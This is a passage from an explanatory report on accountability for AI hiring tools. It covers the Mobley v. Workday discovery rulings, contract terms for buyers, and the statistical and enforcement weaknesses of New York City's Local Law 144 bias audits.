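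- Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

New York City goes further and requires an independent audit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. Its original version required vendors to give deployers documentation about discrimination risks, and required deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law's start date in 2025, so buyers need to check what is now in force before relying on those duties.

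State rules like these mostly make the employer responsible for the result. They give the employer a strong reason to ask the vendor for evidence, but not necessarily the power to get it.

### What a lawsuit can reach

In US civil cases, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most important test of discovery for AI hiring tools. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, and the plaintiffs allege that its AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined.

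In May 2026 the court refused the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' records of applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done to obtain legal advice. The court also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a published "AI Fact Sheet".

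A vendor can therefore tell buyers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who claim the tool harmed them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. That may be sound advice for a company expecting lawsuits, but a buyer should give no weight to a test whose results it cannot see. The EU, by contrast, requires vendors of high-risk systems to put signed test reports in a file that regulators can open.

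The applicants' records were unavailable from Workday for a different reason. Parties have to produce only what they control, and Workday's contracts state that customers own their data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that the ruling depended almost entirely on such contract terms. The plaintiffs can demand the records from the employers, but some employers had told them to ask Workday. The court encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

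Because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, the court did order it to hand over the workforce reports it files with the federal government and its documents for the agency that oversees federal contractors. These records may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they provide little information about applicants to other employers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. It argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. Both points could be true even if the tools discriminate, because the evidence needed to settle the question may be held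 by hundreds of employers.

Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. A useful comparison would check whether the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants is larger at the employers that had switched the feature on.

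HR Dive reports that Workday also objects on legal grounds, arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same. The court will hear Workday's November motion and the dispute over the wider classes on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet established in this case, which began more than three years ago, whether the tools treat any group worse.

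### Terms to put in the contract

A buyer with no statutory right to the evidence has the most leverage before it signs the contract. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias testing, and to agree on what the vendor must do if someone sues or a regulator asks questions. The table gives example contract terms that would cover most of the problems described so far. The time periods in it are only illustrative.

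| Term | What it should provide | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The deployer, or a tester it chooses, may run its own cases through the exact version it will use and publish group-level results | A licence that forbids any test or review |
| Data export | Inputs, scores, thresholds, versions and decisions for every case, in a usable format, within 10 working days and for two years after the contract ends | Each side telling a court that the other has the data |
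| Notice of changes | 60 days' notice of a new model or default threshold, with test results, and use of the old version until the deployer has retested | An update that makes earlier results meaningless |
| Right to suspend | The deployer may switch the tool off without penalty while it investigates a possible gap | Continuing to use a doubtful tool because the fees are due anyway |
| Remedies | The vendor must correct a confirmed gap at its own cost by a fixed date, or refund the fees and let the deployer leave | A promise of fairness with no consequence |

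The last term needs to define a confirmed gap, because a clause such as "The tool shall not be biased" leaves room to argue about which measure counts. The contract could name the error rate, the groups and the largest acceptable gap, say 5 percentage points, and use the three outcomes of the equivalence test described earlier. If the whole interval lies above 5 points, the vendor has to fix the tool. If the interval crosses 5 points, the two sides share the cost of collecting more data.

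The contract should also require at least one test that the vendor will disclose in full. The vendor can keep its lawyers' tests private, but then it should not be able to offer them as evidence. A buyer that insists on owning its data should expect to receive the subpoenas for it, as Workday's customers have, so it needs somebody who can retrieve the records.

### Small deployers

A charity with one benefits adviser, or a company that hires 20 people a year, can hardly do all this. It has too few cases to measure a gap, no statistician, and little chance of getting a vendor like Workday to change its standard terms. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the law requires too much, small organisations may give up useful tools or, more likely, file a form that nobody reads. Some will go back to human judgement, which may be no fairer, as Amsterdam found when it tested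 its caseworkers.

EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The 2026 amendments softened the duty to train staff because of the burden on smaller firms, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire for rights assessments. Most of the other relief helps small vendors. For instance, they can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many companies with up to about 750 employees can now use it too. The simplified form saves the vendor money but could leave a small deployer with less information.

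Cities that use the same tool would do better to share the testing. Suppose 20 cities use one benefits tool and want to detect a difference between false positive rates of 20% in one group and 25% in another. They need about 2,200 applications that should not be flagged, half from each group. Establishing the right answers at three hours per application takes about 6,600 hours. That is more than three years' work for one investigator, but about 330 hours for each city if they split it. Together the cities also have far more bargaining power than any one of them.

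Each city could run the vendor's test kit on its own cases and pass on only the counts, so nobody has to share records of people's ethnicity. Cities should break the counts down by kind of case, so that each can adjust the results to its own mix of applicants. A small city would still have to check that its forms and equipment work as they did in the shared test. A few dozen cases would be too few to measure a gap, but would often be enough to find a fault like the one that let Essex's software accept a tiny photograph.

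## What independent audits establish

Most buyers have to negotiate for evidence about bias, but New York City requires one kind by law. The City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial systems, so New York probably has the longest record of what such a requirement achieves.

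### What employers have to publish

The employer, not the vendor, must get the audit, partly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the employer to post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial and ethnic category used in federal reporting, and each combination of the two. The law does not cover age, so an audit under it would provide no evidence on the age claim against Workday.

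Employers do not have to send the audit to the city, and the law sets no minimum result. An employer could publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Applicants are meant to see the results and decide for themselves. Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request another selection process, but they don't have to offer one.

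The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product even though only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the test.

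### Impact ratios for selections and scores

Suppose an employer's tool selects applicants for interview, and the auditor knows the group of 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Group C | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Unknown | 200 | Not published | Not published | None |

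All three ratios are above 0.80, the level below which US guidelines call for scrutiny. But the calculation leaves out the 200 people whose group is unknown, and the employer has to publish only how many there were. Suppose 60 of them were in group C and the tool selected 6, while another 80 were in group A and it selected 40. Group C's true selection rate would be 30% (48 out of 160) and group A's would still be 50%, so the impact ratio would be 0.60.

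A reader of the published table cannot rule this out. In the most extreme cases, where all 200 belonged to group C, the ratio would be 0.28 if the tool selected none of them and 1.61 if it selected them all. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated such ranges for published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, 28% still could have been. The race or sex of some applicants was missing in 83% of the audits.

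Some tools score each applicant and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. The ratio is still based on the median even if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants.

| | Above the median | Published impact ratio | In the top 10% | Ratio in the top 10% |
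|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (400) | 208 (52%) | 1.00 | 50 (12.5%) | 1.00 |
| Group B (300) | 144 (48%) | 0.92 | 26 (8.7%) | 0.69 |
| Group C (100) | 48 (48%) | 0.92 | 4 (4%) | 0.32 |

The published ratio of 0.92 is correct, but it describes a cut-off that this employer does not use.

Low ratios can also mislead, because the rule compares every group with whichever group did best. Suppose a tool would select half of every group in the long run, and an audit compares 14 groups of 100 people. By chance alone, the highest selection rate would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%, a ratio of roughly 0.7. In the department's worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these chance results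 but also makes disparities affecting the smallest groups harder to see.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, where groups are smaller, so chance may account for some of them. The rule requires employers to publish the number of people in each group, which lets readers calculate margins of error.

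### The missing error rates

An impact ratio does not account for whether the people the tool rejected were qualified. Suppose half of group A and half of group C in the first table are qualified, and the tool selects 160 of the 200 qualified people in group A, missing 20%. It selects 42 people from group C, so the impact ratio is 0.84 regardless of how many of those 42 are qualified. If 40 of them are, the tool also misses 20% of the 50 qualified people in group C. If only 20 are, it misses 60%.

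Even perfectly accurate selection can give a low impact ratio if a smaller share of one group's applicants is qualified. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). A tool that picked applicants at random would fail that test, yet with enough applicants its impact ratios would be close to 1.

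### Whose applicants the audit describes

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The data can be pooled from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on it if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule does not define, the auditor may use test data from another source. The employer must then explain why test data was used and how the auditor obtained it.

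Pooling employers' data helps with small samples but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose ten employers each contribute 100 applicants from each of two groups. Nine select 50 from each group, and the tenth selects 50 from one and 25 from the other. The pooled selection rates are 50% and 47.5%, so all ten can publish an impact ratio of 0.95, although the ratio at the tenth is 0.50. Employers can plausibly differ in this way because they fill different jobs and set different cut-offs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study finding that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

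Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analysis. The rule may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue would learn little about JetBlue from such an audit.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give similar results for every group whatever the real tool does, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool.

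### Few audits, and a weak check on them

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, while others may have decided that the law did not cover their use, sent notices by email, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

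Employers whose audits show poor results have a reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case can cost far more. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the full set would.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

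Auditors found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. This is strong evidence that the city's checks were poor, but it does not show how common breaches are. Nobody has confirmed the 17, and all 32 companies reviewed had published something, so the review could not show how many others should have. The city's reply that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is unconvincing, because most complaints about it would have been misdirected.

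The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI, which sells bias audits. The city promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult its technology office, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible breaches.

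The department's position has probably shifted since then. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and priorities that include algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* adds that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement would produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but they would still contain selection rates and no error rates.

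### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the New York rule, auditors may not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they also may not work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the company being audited still chooses the auditor and normally pays the fee, and it can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to avoid unfavorable findings. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that graded tools as "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic group was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

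*Auditing Work* (2024) is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, including auditors. They disagreed about what independence requires. Many had audited companies they already knew, and some also sold those companies advice. Others thought an auditor should only assess. Two pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One interviewee argued for closer contact, because helping clients keep better records had made a better audit possible. That is a fair point, but a firm other than the auditor can help with the records.

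The interviews suggest that getting complete data was at least as big a problem. Vendors resisted handing over records, and confidentiality agreements were another obstacle. One auditor said that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. Some clients provided limited data at first and gave full access only after the initial results indicated a problem. A misleadingly good first result may therefore have gone unchallenged. One client had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women.

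### What different checks cover

"Independently audited" can refer to very different kinds of check. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certifiers examine the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records, but do not normally measure a product's error rates. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its tool missed 60% of qualified applicants in one group, provided the vendor had assessed the gap between groups and recorded a decision to accept it.

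| Check | What a good result supports | What remains unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | The organisation has procedures for finding and handling bias, and follows them | How often any of its products makes mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Test of the algorithm | One version had certain error rates on the test data | How it performs with the deployer's people, equipment and staff | The National Physical Laboratory's tests of face recognition |
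| Audit of one deployment | The tool, as one deployer used it, had certain results over a set period | Results elsewhere, or after a change | The Cambridge field test in Chelmsford |
| Regulator's inspection | The organisation met the legal duties the regulator examined | Anything those duties do not cover | The ICO's data protection audit of Essex Police |

A New York audit based on one employer's records is an audit of a deployment, though a narrow one. An audit based on pooled data describes how a group of customers used the product. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask which departments and products it covers and request the test results separately.

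Unlike hired auditors, regulators usually have the legal power to demand records, but they may lack the expertise to use them. The Comptroller found that New York's department had not consulted the city's own technology specialists when it reviewed audits.

### Outputs, data and model

As earlier examples showed, an auditor can run paired tests using only a tool's outputs, and can measure error rates by comparing those outputs with the right answers. Neither requires the source code.

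The training data and the model are more useful for finding out why a gap exists. With the data, an auditor can check whether the vendor used past managers' biased ratings as the correct answers in training, and whether it tested the tool on cases from the training data. With the model, the auditor can remove an input such as career breaks and see whether the gap shrinks. An auditor with full access to the model still needs a complete log of decisions.

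The system an auditor tested may differ from the one in use. An employer can check by comparing the version, settings and threshold in the audit report with those in its own log. If they don't match, the system in use needs a new test. Comparing digital fingerprints calculated from the model files is more reliable than comparing version names, which a vendor might forget to update.

New York requires employers to publish only the date they began using the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether changes in a tool's results between 2023 and 2024 came from the software or the applicants.

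### Limited audits as a first step

One of the experts interviewed for *Auditing Work* argued that the law was a flawed first attempt, but that later attempts would be no better without it. There is some evidence for this view. The law produced a public record, and researchers found most of the weaknesses described here by analysing it. The city's review of 32 companies started from lists that outside researchers had compiled. Some auditors also said the law had prompted clients to document their systems properly for the first time.

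The argument is weaker when it comes to applicants. Few of them will find an audit, and those who do cannot learn from it whether the tool wrongly rejects people like them. A limited audit can also do harm if companies overstate what it shows. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

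A first step has to lead to a second, but the improvements the city promised after the Comptroller's review concern complaints and enforcement, and would not change what an audit measures. Some changes to the audits would cost very little, such as publishing each employer's results separately, how many people the tool selected whose group is unknown, and which version of the tool was tested.

Measuring error rates would take more work, because somebody has to assess rejected applicants, but even a small check can reveal a large problem. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 58 people from group C. If recruiters assessed a random 30 of them without seeing the tool's decisions, they would find about 5 qualified people if the tool missed 20% of those it should have selected, and about 16 if it missed 60%.
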